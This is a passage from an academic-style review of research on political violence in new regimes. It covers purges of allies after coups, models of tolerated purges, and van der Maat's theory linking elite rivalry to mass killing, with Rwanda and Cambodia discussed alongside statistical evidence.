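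Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found that in the West Bank and Gaza, Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled than in areas where its own control was incomplete. They attribute this to Israel's far greater power, which allowed it to gather information inside its opponents' territory. Rex Douglass found that the South Vietnamese government also obtained information in contested and rebel-held areas. Communities that provided more information suffered more selective violence but less indiscriminate violence. Douglass suggests that the threat of indiscriminate attacks led people to inform.

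These cases are evidence against a close link between controlling a place and knowing who one's enemies are, but not against the idea that selective killing depends on information. A new ruler who inherits a capable secret police may be able to kill selectively long before controlling the country.

Other studies suggest that changes in control matter as much as its level. In Jennifer Ziemke's data from Angola, armed groups abused civilians more when they were losing ground, perhaps because they feared mass defection. Kalyvas's theory implies that civil wars are deadlier when control changes hands often, and that a long stalemate may involve little killing.

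In wars with clear front lines, an armed group may not need informers. Laia Balcells studied killings behind the lines in the Spanish Civil War, where the two sides were armed wings of existing political parties. The first wave was worst in communities where the political camps had been closely matched in prewar elections. In Vietnam, by contrast, there was less killing where military control was closely balanced. Later waves in Spain were worst where the first had been severe, which suggests that revenge was a motive.

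### Do semi-democracies repress most?

Some researchers have reported a similar peak when comparing whole countries. Fein's *More Murder in the Middle* compared Freedom House's rankings of political freedom with abuses such as torture and extrajudicial execution, coded from Amnesty International's reports for 1987. Countries that mixed democratic and autocratic institutions tended to be the most repressive. One explanation is that such regimes let opponents organise but give them too little influence to persuade them to stop protesting.

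Later work casts doubt on this finding. *When do democracies repress less* (2021) describes several studies that found that only full democracy reduced repression, and that countries below that threshold did not differ systematically. Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, note that more than 100 studies had failed to settle the question, partly because researchers assumed the shape of the relationship in advance and defined the middle arbitrarily. Using a machine-learning method that does not assume a shape, they found the most consistent support for a peak in the middle for minor civil conflict, and no support for one for repression.

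Hegre, Gates and colleagues (2001), in *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?*, studied 152 countries from 1816 to 1992 and found that intermediate regimes were the most prone to civil war, even after they had time to stabilise. But many studies identify such regimes with the Polity index, and *The effect of political regime on civil war* shows that parts of this index record violent competition between factions, up to and including civil war. A country can therefore score in the middle of the scale because it is already fighting. This is circular in much the same way as dating the end of consolidation by the end of the killing.

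Political change may also be more dangerous than being partly democratic. Davenport's *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* examined 137 countries from 1976 to 1996. Established democracies generally repressed less, but movement towards democracy tended to increase repression, especially political restrictions, though not to the highest levels of killing. Domestic and international conflict often mattered more than either. The finding about change is more relevant to consolidation than Fein's comparison, because a country's place on a scale of democracy is a poor guide to whether anyone can remove its ruler.

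### From villages to a struggle for a state

Kalyvas's theory predicts where killing happens within a war and makes no prediction about its timing or intensity. Applying it to consolidation requires assuming that a ruler who gains control over time behaves like an armed group whose control varies from place to place. On that assumption, a ruler who starts level with a rival should kill few people at first, more after becoming dominant, and fewer again once control is complete. The basic contest model instead predicts the greatest effort at the start. The dates of killings could help decide between these predictions if researchers measure control separately from violence.

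The prediction that complete control brings little killing is the hardest to apply outside civil war. In a civil war, people who suffer indiscriminate violence can often turn to the other side, which gives an armed group a reason for restraint. When a ruler is secure across the whole country, there is no other side to turn to and no defection to deter, so the theory gives the ruler less reason to kill but also less to lose by killing. Kalyvas accepts that state terror follows a different logic from violence in civil war. A ruler can also control territory without being secure in office. *Genocidal Consolidation* (van der Maat 2020) reports that about 40% of mass violence episodes targeted people in areas of secure territorial control.

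Regime elites face some of the same choices as villagers. An officer who reports a plot will suffer if it succeeds anyway, so officers should be more willing to inform when the ruler looks likely to survive. But a village can stay divided for years, whereas a ruler who waits for better information about a plot may be overthrown. The advantage of surprise could therefore make parity much more dangerous among elites than among villagers.

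Evidence on struggles for control of a state is thinner. The historian Donald Greer's 1935 study of executions during the French revolutionary Terror of 1793–1794 found that most took place in Paris, near the frontier and in regions in revolt, where the new authorities faced the most serious challenges. Greer concluded that the Terror was used mainly against opponents, but he did not adjust for population, which matters a lot for a city as large as Paris.

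Besley and Persson, in *The Logic of Political Violence*, model a government and an opposition that can each use violence to hold or take power. The result is peace when neither side uses violence, repression when only the government does, and civil war when both do. In their data, violence within a country was associated with shocks that can affect wages and foreign aid, but only where political institutions did little to protect whoever was out of power.

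## Purges of allies after taking power

The people who help a ruler take power usually keep their troops, offices and contacts afterwards, so they are also best placed to remove that ruler. In July 1968, three officers, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash, led the coup that brought the Baath Party to power in Iraq. Al-Bakr became president, while al-Tikriti took the defence ministry and Ammash the interior ministry. Within a few years, al-Bakr had sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador and dismissed al-Tikriti on suspicion of plotting a coup. An assassin later killed al-Tikriti in Kuwait.

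In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) give two reasons rulers fear allies like these. The allies have already shown they are willing to overthrow a government. They also have the strongest claim to share power, and can use it to fill a ministry or a branch of the armed forces with their own supporters.

### How dictators fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik studied dictators who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

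| Cause of removal | Dictators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders were still the most common cause of removal among dictators who had lasted at least a year. Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his count of 205 includes Nikita Khrushchev, whom Leonid Brezhnev replaced in 1964.

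The table leaves out rulers who died of natural causes or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or hereditary succession. According to Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), about two thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period broke the rules, so insiders forced out well under 68% of all dictators. Only about a third of the changes involved overt violence.

### Gaining power by stealth

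In a dictatorship, no court can make a ruler honour an agreement with allies. The allies' only real protection is the threat of a coup, and Svolik explains how a ruler can gradually weaken that threat.

1. The ruler starts as the first among equals and takes slightly more power than the allies agreed to, for example by giving a key post to a loyalist.
2. The allies can't be sure what the ruler is doing or whether a coup would succeed. They may therefore let a small power grab pass.
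3. The extra power makes a future coup less likely to succeed, so the ruler can try again.
4. After several successful grabs, the allies can no longer stop the ruler.

Svolik calls a regime a contested autocracy while allies can still credibly threaten the ruler, and an established autocracy once they can't. He expects few rulers to become established, because allies will often resist before it is too late. Those who do, such as Stalin and Fidel Castro, tend to rule for a long time and to lose power for reasons unrelated to their allies. For example, a foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein and a popular uprising brought down Gaddafi. An established autocrat is safe from his allies but may not have secure control of the country.

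Councils and committees that meet regularly can protect allies by making power grabs easier to notice, but allies who notice a grab can't always stop it. When the heads of Chile's armed forces took power in 1973, each had one vote, decisions had to be unanimous, and the chair was supposed to rotate. Augusto Pinochet, the army chief and first chair, pressed the others to give up rotation and accept majority decisions. Gustavo Leigh, the air force chief, opposed Pinochet's growing power, and Pinochet expelled him from the junta and the air force in 1978.

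### The largest purge that elites will tolerate

Pinochet acted openly, and Sudduth argues that most purges are just as visible. Rulers may even want purges to be seen. Saddam Hussein used to announce the names of officers suspected of disloyalty, and Kim Jong-un dismissed a powerful uncle in front of a party meeting in 2013. To explain why other elites don't respond with a coup, Sudduth uses a two-period game in which everyone can see what the ruler does.

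1. In the first period, the ruler chooses the size of a purge, c, where zero means no purge. Carrying out a purge costs the ruler k.
2. The elites see the purge and can stage a coup immediately, which succeeds with probability p1. If they wait, the purge takes effect and lowers their later chance of success from p2 to p2/(1 + c).
3. In the second period, the ruler has resources worth 1 to divide. A coup would leave its winner with a smaller prize, π, because fighting is wasteful. The ruler offers the elites exactly what they could expect from a coup, which is πp2/(1 + c), and they accept.
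4. The elites therefore compare πp1, the value of a coup now, with πp2/(1 + c), the value of waiting. They tolerate the purge if c is no larger than p2/p1 − 1.

Suppose that p1 is 0.2, p2 is 0.5 and the prize is 0.8. The largest purge the elites will tolerate is 0.5/0.2 − 1 = 1.5. A purge of that size cuts their later chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, and their share of the resources from 0.40 to 0.16. The ruler gains the difference of 0.24, so the purge is worthwhile if the ruler loses no more than that by carrying it out. The table shows how the result changes with the elites' current strength.

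| Elites' chance now (p1) | Largest tolerated purge (c) | Elites' later share | Ruler's gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The weaker the elites are today, the larger the purge they will accept. In the main example, the ruler's purge cancels the recovery they were expecting, so their chance of winning is 0.2 in both periods. They never face the rapid loss of power that leads to fighting in Powell's models, so they have no reason to strike first.

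If the elites are stronger now than they expect to be later, a purge would only give them more reason to stage a coup, so the ruler does not attempt one. The elites stage a coup anyway, because the ruler in this game cannot pay them off in the first period. Sudduth notes that allowing such payments would not change the conclusion about purges.

The main difference from Svolik's model is that the allies' strength can recover for reasons unrelated to the ruler. In Svolik's model, only the ruler's actions change their strength, so a power grab always leaves them weaker. They would rebel if they could see the power grab clearly, so the ruler needs secrecy.

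Sudduth's result depends on the purge taking time to weaken the elites. This is often realistic, since dismissed officers can call on their supporters until the new commanders establish themselves. But killing many officers at once could weaken the elites before they could respond. Sudduth sets such purges aside as very rare, so the game is a poor guide to when the deadliest purges happen.

### Purges in the years after a coup

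To test the theory, Sudduth had to identify times when elites were temporarily weak, and chose the years just after a successful coup. The reasoning follows Sudduth's work with Bell. A successful coup is evidence that the ruler has support, so it deters undecided officers at first, but that evidence soon becomes outdated.

Gaafar Nimeiry, who took power in Sudan in 1969, later dismissed three officers from the group behind the coup. One of them, Major el Atta, tried to overthrow him, but other officers refused to join and forces loyal to Nimeiry fought back. The plotters had acted too soon, and Nimeiry had their leaders executed.

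Sudduth's data on purges from 1969 to 2003 show the predicted pattern. Rulers who came to power by coup were most likely to purge military and security elites at the start of their rule, when other rulers were least likely to do so. The estimates imply that, after one year in office, a ruler who took power by coup had about three times the odds of carrying out a purge as a similar ruler who did not. After six years, the odds were about 1.4 times as high, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

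Punishment of enemies explains little of the pattern in new rulers' purges. Sudduth's count already leaves out officers who had resisted the coup, and also excluding people removed for their ties to the previous government eliminates only 17 of its 320 leader-years with a purge. A shortage of remaining rivals doesn't explain the decline in purges either, since each past purge made another one more likely.

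The estimated risk of being overthrown also fits the theory. After one year, rulers who had taken power in a coup had about a third of other rulers' odds of losing office to a coup. This advantage was statistically significant for only about three years, but the higher rate of purges lasted about six, so some of the extra purges may have happened after the ruler's temporary protection had ended.

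Other evidence suggests that coups make further coups more likely. Goldring and Matthews cite a 1990 study by John Londregan and Keith Poole, which found that a successful coup raises a country's risk of another for up to six years. Sudduth makes a different comparison, asking whether rulers who came in by coup are safer than other dictators. Sudduth also combines coups that replaced a whole regime with those that changed only the leader. Sudduth and Bell later found that forcible regime change protects rulers much better than a change of leader alone, so Sudduth's average may hide a large difference between the two kinds of coup.

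### Fear or opportunity?

A more common view is that rulers purge when they feel threatened. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, argues that African rulers exclude ethnic groups from government because of a commitment problem between elites who share control of the state. On this view, a new ruler who faces a high risk of a coup removes rival groups to reduce it, even though they may then rebel and start a civil war.

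Rulers in Sudduth's game also purge out of fear, but they fear a future coup. A purge would gain them nothing if the elites were not going to regain their strength. The two theories therefore differ mainly on whether purges happen when the current risk of a coup is high or low.

Rulers who took power without a coup provide the clearest evidence against the idea that immediate danger drives purges. Their risk of facing a coup was highest at the start, when they purged least. Sudduth's yearly estimates of coup risk also count against this idea, but less directly. When a ruler's risk was one percentage point lower relative to the country's median, the odds of a purge were roughly 11% higher. Lower risk was also associated with purges of more senior officers.

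Rulers sometimes move against strong rivals. President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, but Amin still had the support of most of the army and seized power in 1971. In Guinea-Bissau, President João Bernardo Vieira dismissed the military chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, in 1998 and immediately faced a rebellion. In Sudduth's game, which assumes full information, neither president would have acted. They may have misjudged their rivals' strength or, as Roessler's account suggests, thought that waiting was even more dangerous.

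If Sudduth is right, a burst of purges soon after a coup is a sign that the ruler is briefly safe. The purges may still help make the consolidation phase violent, but insecurity alone would not explain their timing.

### Which allies lose their posts?

Goldring and Matthews studied coups between 1948 and 2000 that replaced a whole regime. They looked at 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and party executives, that governed after these coups. They counted members as purged only if the ruler expelled them from the ruling body and they lost all other powerful posts. By this strict measure, rulers purged 31 of the 289. The table shows how the rate varied with a member's background and role in the coup.

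| Background | Purged among leading plotters | Purged among others |
|---|---|---|
| Military or security | 14 of 82 (17.1%) | 4 of 114 (3.5%) |
| Civilian | 1 of 9 (11.1%) | 12 of 84 (14.3%) |

Goldring and Matthews explain the pattern as a tradeoff between the danger an ally poses and the ally's usefulness. A ruler needs military and security chiefs to deal with protests and foreign enemies, but the chiefs who planned the coup have shown that they could plan another. Civilian allies are usually easier to do without.

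By the same reasoning, civilian plotters should have been the most likely targets, since they are dangerous and easier to replace. The data do not support this, although nine civilian plotters are too few to settle the question. Five of them were Communist ministers in Czechoslovakia, where civilians led the 1948 takeover and continued to govern together. In Afghanistan, President Nur Muhammad Taraki kept Hafizullah Amin, a civilian who had helped lead the 1978 coup, in government, and Amin later had Taraki assassinated.

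These results are associations in a non-random sample. Some of the juntas lasted only days, which left little time for a purge. The Iraqi case shows that even a ruler who removes the leading plotters may miss the greatest threat. Saddam Hussein had played only a small part in the 1968 coup, but he forced al-Bakr to resign in 1979 and became president.

*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021), an earlier study, covers a wider range of regimes, including some that did not begin with a coup. It follows 572 members of 16 ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020. Rulers purged 32% of the members who had been there from the start of the regime, compared with 11% of those who joined later. Founding members had bargained for their posts when the ruler most needed help, and they often knew each other well enough to plot together.

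The study found little evidence that rulers purged founding members especially early. This seems to conflict with Sudduth's results, but the two samples are very different. More than a quarter of the 572 people in the study sat in the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's main decision-making body, while Sudduth's early peak in purges applies to military and security elites under rulers who took power in a coup.

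### Power grabs after failed coups

A failed coup can give a ruler a similar opportunity to a successful one. It exposes disloyal officers and removes some of the people who could organise another attempt. Elites who stayed out of the plot may also accept a stronger ruler, because they could have lost their positions if a rival group had won.

Dictatorships usually become more personalist very slowly. On a personalism scale from 0 to 1, their average score between 1946 and 2010 rose by about 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt, but by about 0.06 when the ruler survived one. Most of the increase came within two years of the attempt. It was concentrated in control of the security forces, which rulers tightened by promoting loyalists and creating new armed units as well as through purges. In Iraq, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 after the head of the security service, Nadhim Kazzar, led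 a failed coup in 1973.

In Sudduth's data, having survived a coup attempt roughly doubled the odds of a purge. This finding can't settle the disagreement between Roessler and Sudduth, because a failed coup both gives the ruler a reason to be afraid and weakens the elites, and either change could lead to a purge.

Rulers also seem to choose different targets after a failed coup than after a successful one. Laure Bokobza and colleagues, whose work Goldring and Matthews discuss, found that after failed coups dictators mainly removed senior ministers and those in strategic posts such as defence, while keeping more loyal and experienced ones. After a successful coup, helping the ruler take power gave military allies little protection.

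### Dismissal, prison and execution

Most purges do not kill anyone. In a 2021 study of 91 people who had been purged, Goldring and Matthews recorded the worst punishment each person received within three years of leaving office.

| Punishment | Founding members | Later members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond removal | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Prison or house arrest | 23 | 8 | 31 |
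| Execution | 2 | 20 | 22 |

Rulers executed about a quarter of the people they purged, but only two of the 46 founding members. Goldring and Matthews suggest that executing a powerful founder could provoke the victim's supporters and convince other elites that they might be next. In Equatorial Guinea, Francisco Macías Nguema reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, the deputy defence minister, feared that he would be killed too. He overthrew Macías in 1979 and had him executed.

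Leniency can also be dangerous. In the 1970s, President Agostinho Neto of Angola expelled Nito Alves, a former interior minister, from the ruling party's leadership but left him free while an investigation continued. Alves organised a coup attempt in which his followers killed seven senior hostages, and Neto then had him executed. Prison is a compromise, because it separates rivals from their supporters without making them martyrs.

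A larger dataset suggests that violent purges may come later in a ruler's career. *Purging Militaries* (Sudduth 2021) records 1,007 purges of military and security elites by 566 leaders in 116 countries between 1965 and 2005. Most of these leaders never carried out a violent purge, even though arrests count as violent along with killings. Violent purges were much more common among former soldiers and rebels who ruled for more than ten years. These rulers may have needed time to gain enough control to use violence against their own commanders, or the kind of ruler who lasts that long may have been able to do so from the start.

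Purges of officers are also a poor guide to how many civilians a government kills. Some purges accompany mass killing, but in Sudduth's data, governments that had removed more than 100 officers at once in the previous five years tended to kill fewer civilians. Smaller purges had no clear effect. Large purges mostly remove middle- and lower-ranking officers, and an army that has lost many of them may be less able or willing to carry out orders to kill.

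## Mass killing during struggles inside a regime

Some rulers start mass killings of civilians while dangerous rivals still sit in their own government. Van der Maat treats this as a puzzle because mass killing gives the victims' group a reason to resist and may bring in foreign armies, while a purge may provoke a coup. A cautious leader who wanted to destroy a minority or a social class would therefore deal with rivals before starting the killing.

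Van der Maat argues that killing outsiders can help a leader defeat rivals. This would fill a gap in Sudduth's account of purges, in which a ruler cannot safely purge elites while they are strong. According to van der Maat, the ruler can weaken them first by attacking outsiders. He calls this process "genocidal consolidation", using "genocidal" in its popular sense of mass violence against civilians, not its legal one.

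### From rivalry to purge

The theory has five stages, which partly overlap.

1. **Rivalry.** Two factions share control of a regime. Each would be safer without the other, and neither can credibly promise not to strike first.
2. **Raising militias.** The leader arms groups that rivals do not control. They are often made up of poor young people, who gain loot, power and status from the violence. They are no match for trained soldiers, but they can terrorise civilians.
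3. **Signalling support.** The militias kill in public and attack anyone who protects the victims. Most people keep quiet or join in out of fear, so the leader appears to have broad support even if most people privately object.
4. **Undermining rivals' followers.** Local officials and officers have to help with the killing, stand aside or resist.
5. **Purging rivals.** Rivals who have lost their followers can no longer defend themselves, and the leader removes them as traitors.

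The argument depends mostly on the fourth stage. A direct attack on a rival general would give all the general's followers a reason to fight back together. An attack on a third group lets them take the safer option of doing nothing. The leader also learns from their choices who is loyal, so the militias can target those who resist. The leader mostly needs people to stay passive, while the rival needs followers who will risk their lives.

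If the theory is right, a guarantee of peace between the leader's group and the victims' group might not prevent the killing, because the leader gains security from the violence itself. In the bargaining models, by contrast, violence is wasteful and both sides would like to avoid it.

### Rwanda in 1994

By early 1994, Rwanda's government, led by members of the Hutu majority, had signed a peace deal with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army led by members of the Tutsi minority. Hutu politicians and officers were split between reformists and hardliners. The leading hardliners belonged to the Akazu, a network around the president's family. Political murders, mob attacks on officials and a build-up of militias made the months before the genocide very unstable.

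On 6 April, attackers shot down a plane, killing President Juvénal Habyarimana and the army's chief of staff. Reformists took command of the divided army. For three days, the army and the hardliner-controlled Presidential Guard exchanged gunfire and artillery fire in and around the capital. Meanwhile, the hardliners began killing Tutsi civilians.

The main militia, the Interahamwe, recruited among the poor. Homeless and unemployed people joined after the killing started. Its members killed mostly by day and ordered Hutu they met on the way to join the mob. They forced Hutu who had tried to save Tutsi to kill the people they had protected or die as traitors. Some Hutu helped Tutsi at night or when alone, but could not stop the killing when they were in a crowd. Their behaviour fits van der Maat's claim that public participation exaggerated the hardliners' support.

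Resistance was strongest where the reformists were dominant, because local officials there rallied people against the killing. But as the hardliners took over neighbouring districts, their militias were free to raid the places that still resisted. Some officials gave in or stepped down, and the militias killed or drove out most of the rest. Within two weeks, the genocide had reached every region under government control. By then, the hardliners had also removed the reformist general Marcel Gatsinzi, the rest of the reformist military command and every reformist prefect (prefects were in charge of regional security).

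The militias killed over half a million Tutsi, almost two thirds of the Tutsi population, according to *Why Autocrats Kill*, van der Maat's essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The killing began so soon after the president's death that it is hard to separate the seizure of power from its consolidation.

The hardliners defeated their Hutu rivals but lost the country to the RPF after three and a half months. Van der Maat argues that targeting their rivals still made sense for them, because a coup is a more immediate danger than a rebel army and leaves less chance of escape. Some leading members of the Akazu evaded capture for three years. But the violence also helped bring about the hardliners' defeat, as senior officers went into hiding and the army put up remarkably little resistance to the rebels.

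### Cambodia from 1975 to 1979

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, won Cambodia's civil war in April 1975. Its factions had cooperated during the war, but their rivalry turned violent after victory. Pol Pot raised a force of young peasants from the Southwestern Zone and sent them to impose the revolution elsewhere. He also targeted the Northwest, a rival's base, for the heaviest rice seizures, which caused starvation there. By 1979, he had purged the leaders of five of the country's six zones and more than half of the movement's highest-ranking members.

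The most dangerous rivals were communists trained in Vietnam, whose base was in the east. An early attempt to purge them failed, and the east was the last region to suffer mass killing. Van der Maat writes that purges of the eastern leaders followed mass violence in the region. But he also notes that troops loyal to the zone's leader, So Phim, rebelled after Pol Pot purged him, and that Pol Pot responded with indiscriminate violence. This does not fit the theory neatly, because at least some of the killing in the east was a response to resistance to a purge rather than preparation for it.

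As in Rwanda, an army based abroad ended Pol Pot's regime. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978, after he had eliminated most of his domestic rivals.

### Does rivalry predict mass killing?

Van der Maat tested the theory on non-democracies between 1950 and 2004. He left out developed and very small countries because none of them had experienced this kind of killing. His threshold for mass killing is 10,000 civilian deaths a year. Of the 31 campaigns he lists since 1945, 12 took place outside guerrilla wars or spread far from the areas where rebels were active. He treats these 12 as possible cases of genocidal consolidation, though they have little in common except that fighting guerrillas does not explain them.

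He counted a country as having elite rivalry if it had a coup, a failed coup, or a rumour or allegation of one.

| | Country-years | Mass killing began outside guerrilla war | Mass killing began as a counter-guerrilla campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| With elite rivalry | 292 | 6 (2.05%) | 5 (1.71%) |
| Without elite rivalry | 2,272 | 6 (0.26%) | 14 (0.62%) |

Mass killing outside guerrilla war was about eight times as likely to begin when there was elite rivalry. But this ratio depends on just six cases with rivalry and six without. If one of the cases with rivalry were reclassified as having none, the ratio would fall to between five and six. If two were, it would fall to about four.

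The relationship between rivalry and mass killing remained statistically significant after van der Maat adjusted for income, population, type of regime and guerrilla conflict, but the relationship between counter-guerrilla campaigns and mass killing did not. Mass killing is still very rare during rivalry. For a typical non-democracy, rivalry raised the estimated risk from almost zero to 0.6% a year (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.5%).

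This measure includes rumoured and alleged coups, which is a weakness because governments sometimes invent plots. Van der Maat also estimated each leader's risk of an actual coup attempt, and this estimate predicted mass killing too. However, one of its strongest inputs is whether the leader took office within the previous two years, so it is hard to separate the effect of rivalry from other effects of being new in power in this second test.

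### Purges and the leaders' later fates

If leaders kill outsiders to defeat rivals, purges should be common during the killing. Van der Maat counted only purges of named people who had armed followers and could have threatened the leader, such as senior officers and heads of the secret police.

| Years compared | Years with an elite purge | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing outside guerrilla war | 22 of 44 | 50% |
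| All years without such killing | 130 of 998 | 13% |
| Counter-guerrilla mass killing | 12 of 105 | 11% |
| High-risk years without such killing | 59 of 254 | 23% |
| Other years under the leaders responsible for such killing | 3 of 87 | 3% |

The last row suggests that these leaders did not simply purge constantly. But the 44 years of killing come from only 12 campaigns, so they provide much less evidence than 44 separate cases would. The overlap also does not show that the killing made the purges possible, because a leader who feared a coup or wanted to remake society might have attacked both groups for the same reason.

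The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Sudduth's finding that governments killed fewer civilians after very large purges, because van der Maat studied the removal of powerful rivals during or soon after mass killing, not large-scale dismissals before it.

To test whether the strategy worked, van der Maat compared ten leaders who began such killing with 357 leader records that had a similar estimated risk of doing so. Within five years, the ten were significantly less likely to have died violently or gone to prison. They also seemed less likely to lose power to people inside the regime, but this result was just short of statistical significance. They appeared more likely to be removed by rebels or foreign armies, though that difference was not significant either.

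The comparison excludes any leader whom rivals overthrew in a coup before the death toll reached the threshold for mass killing, so the data may make the strategy look safer than it is. Leaders who survive the immediate danger can also be overthrown later. President Grégoire Kayibanda of Rwanda, whose government oversaw massacres of Tutsi in 1963 and 1964, was deposed by Habyarimana in a 1973 coup, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Rwanda 1962 present*. Burundi's Michel Micombero fell to a coup in 1976, less than five years after the mass killing there began.

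### How soon after taking power did the killing begin?

The twelve campaigns also allow a rough check of the claim that mass killing is most likely to begin soon after a takeover. The table gives van der Maat's start year for each campaign and the date the leader took power.

| Leader and country | Took power | Killing began | Within about two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao Zedong, China | October 1949 | 1949 | Yes |
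| Grégoire Kayibanda, Rwanda | October 1961 | 1963 | Borderline |
| Suharto, Indonesia | October 1965 to March 1966 | 1965 | Yes |
| Yakubu Gowon, Nigeria | August 1966 | 1966 | Yes |
| Idi Amin, Uganda | January 1971 | 1971 | Yes |
| Pol Pot, Cambodia | April 1975 | 1975 | Yes |
| Slobodan Milošević, Serbia | May 1989 | 1991 | Borderline |
| Théodore Sindikubwabo, Rwanda | April 1994 | 1994 | Yes |
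| Mao Zedong, China | October 1949 | 1958 | No |
| Mao Zedong, China | October 1949 | 1966 | No |
| Michel Micombero, Burundi | 1966 | 1972 | No |
| Omar al-Bashir, Sudan | June 1989 | 2002 | No |

Eight of the twelve mass killings (67%) began within about two years of a new leader taking power, although new leaders account for only 621 of the 2,564 country-years (24%). The rate was therefore about 1.3% a year under new leaders, about six times the 0.2% under others.

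If such killing were equally likely to begin in any year, eight or more of the twelve cases would begin under new leaders only about once in 450 times. But two of the eight cases counted under new leaders are borderline. The massacres in Rwanda began in December 1963, slightly more than two years after Kayibanda became president, though less than two years after independence. Milošević had been president of Serbia for more than two years when the war in Croatia escalated, and had led Serbia's Communist Party since 1986. If both count as later cases, six of the twelve began under new leaders, which would happen by chance about once in 21 times. These odds also assume that the cases are independent, although Mao accounts for three of them.

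Van der Maat argues that at least three of the four later campaigns also began during serious rivalry. Mao was in open conflict with his deputy in 1966, two factions were competing for power in Burundi by 1972, and al-Bashir had split with his former ally Hassan al-Turabi. On this reading, leaders can become insecure again long after they take power. But few dictators have no rivals, so anyone who looks for one after the killing has begun will often find one.

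Two other cases raise doubts about whether the killing always followed the seizure of power. In Indonesia, the army and its allies began killing alleged communists in October 1965, when Suharto commanded the army but Sukarno was still president. The killing helped Suharto take power. In Rwanda in 1994, the killing started before Sindikubwabo's interim government took office.

The sample suggests that new leaders are more likely to begin this kind of killing, but it is too small to show how much more likely. It also doesn't show that most of the deaths occur early. The timing doesn't identify the cause either, because a movement that has spent years planning to remake society will often get its first chance to do so when it wins power.

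### Is ideology a better explanation?

In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues that leaders use mass killing to achieve goals such as a rapid transition to communism or the removal of an ethnic group they see as a threat. Scott Straus argues that the stories leaders tell about whom their country belongs to affect how they respond to a crisis, and that leaders are more likely to see a group as a danger if those stories exclude it.

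Van der Maat accepts that ideology plays a part but objects to it as an explanation for mass killing. The same ideology can justify many policies, and Pol Pot's choice of the Northwest for the heaviest rice seizures also hurt a rival. Ideologies tend to last for decades, so they cannot easily explain why killing begins in a particular year. Researchers may also call leaders more radical because they killed more people, which would make the explanation circular.

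Leader Maynard (2022) replies directly to the second objection in *Ideology and Mass Killing*. He argues that ideology can help explain timing because ideologies gain and lose followers and their content changes. He also rejects the choice between ideology and strategy. In his view, leaders who order mass killings usually do so for security reasons, but their ideology leads them to see civilians as a threat and killing as the only way to deal with it. The Ottoman government, for example, feared that Armenians would side with Russia in the First World War, but other European empires had similar fears about minorities and did not try to exterminate them.

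This argument exposes a gap in the theory of rivalry. In van der Maat's data, mass killing outside guerrilla war began in only six of the 292 country-years with rivalry, so something else must distinguish those six. Rivalry can explain why the Rwandan hardliners needed a test of loyalty, but not why killing Tutsi became that test. Leader Maynard points out that an ideology can influence even people who don't believe in it, because it determines what they must do to appear loyal. This account fits the Hutu who killed in a crowd and helped Tutsi at night as well as van der Maat's does.

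The evidence on leaders' fates does not settle the dispute either. Van der Maat argues that fanatics who ignored their own safety would have lost power violently more often, not less. That counts against reckless zeal as an explanation, but the hardliners in Leader Maynard's account are concerned with security and would also want to survive.

The two positions are closer than they appear. In the 2020 article, van der Maat calls his theory agnostic about ideology, and Leader Maynard cites it as an example of work that treats strategy and ideology as intertwined. Van der Maat's later book, *Elite Rivalry, Mass Killing and Genocide in Authoritarian Regimes* (2024), favors rivalry more strongly, presenting the Rwandan and Cambodian genocides as ["better explained by elite rivalry"] than by ideology. But it also includes Ivory Coast as a case in which rivalry and ideology were both present without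 mass killing, so even together the two are not enough to cause it.

### War and political upheaval

Another explanation is that leaders kill civilians because they fear losing a war. Straus argues that the Hutu leadership turned to genocide in a desperate attempt to defeat the RPF. Van der Maat objects that much of the killing took place far from any rebels, in areas where the government could have picked out individual opponents. Fear of losing the war also does not explain why Hutu hardliners attacked Hutu rivals. Nor does it explain the killing in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge had already thoroughly defeated the previous government.

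In his first statistical model, however, guerrilla conflict somewhere in the country was at least as strongly associated with the start of these killings as elite rivalry was. War may make militias easier to raise and a minority easier to portray as an enemy. It can also divide a regime over whether to negotiate, as it did in Rwanda, so war and rivalry are not fully separate explanations.

Barbara Harff's 2003 study *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and found that 35 of them led to genocide or political mass murder. Almost every such episode in the period happened during or just after political upheaval. A model with six factors, including autocratic rule, an exclusionary ideology and earlier genocides, distinguished the 35 from the rest with 74% accuracy.

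Harff's results support the idea that the period around a takeover is dangerous, but "upheaval" includes civil wars and collapsing governments as well as struggles among new rulers. Her results also suggest that an exclusionary ideology helps explain which crises turn into genocide. Rivalry may therefore add most to the danger in regimes that already regard part of the population as an enemy.

### Which killings belong together?

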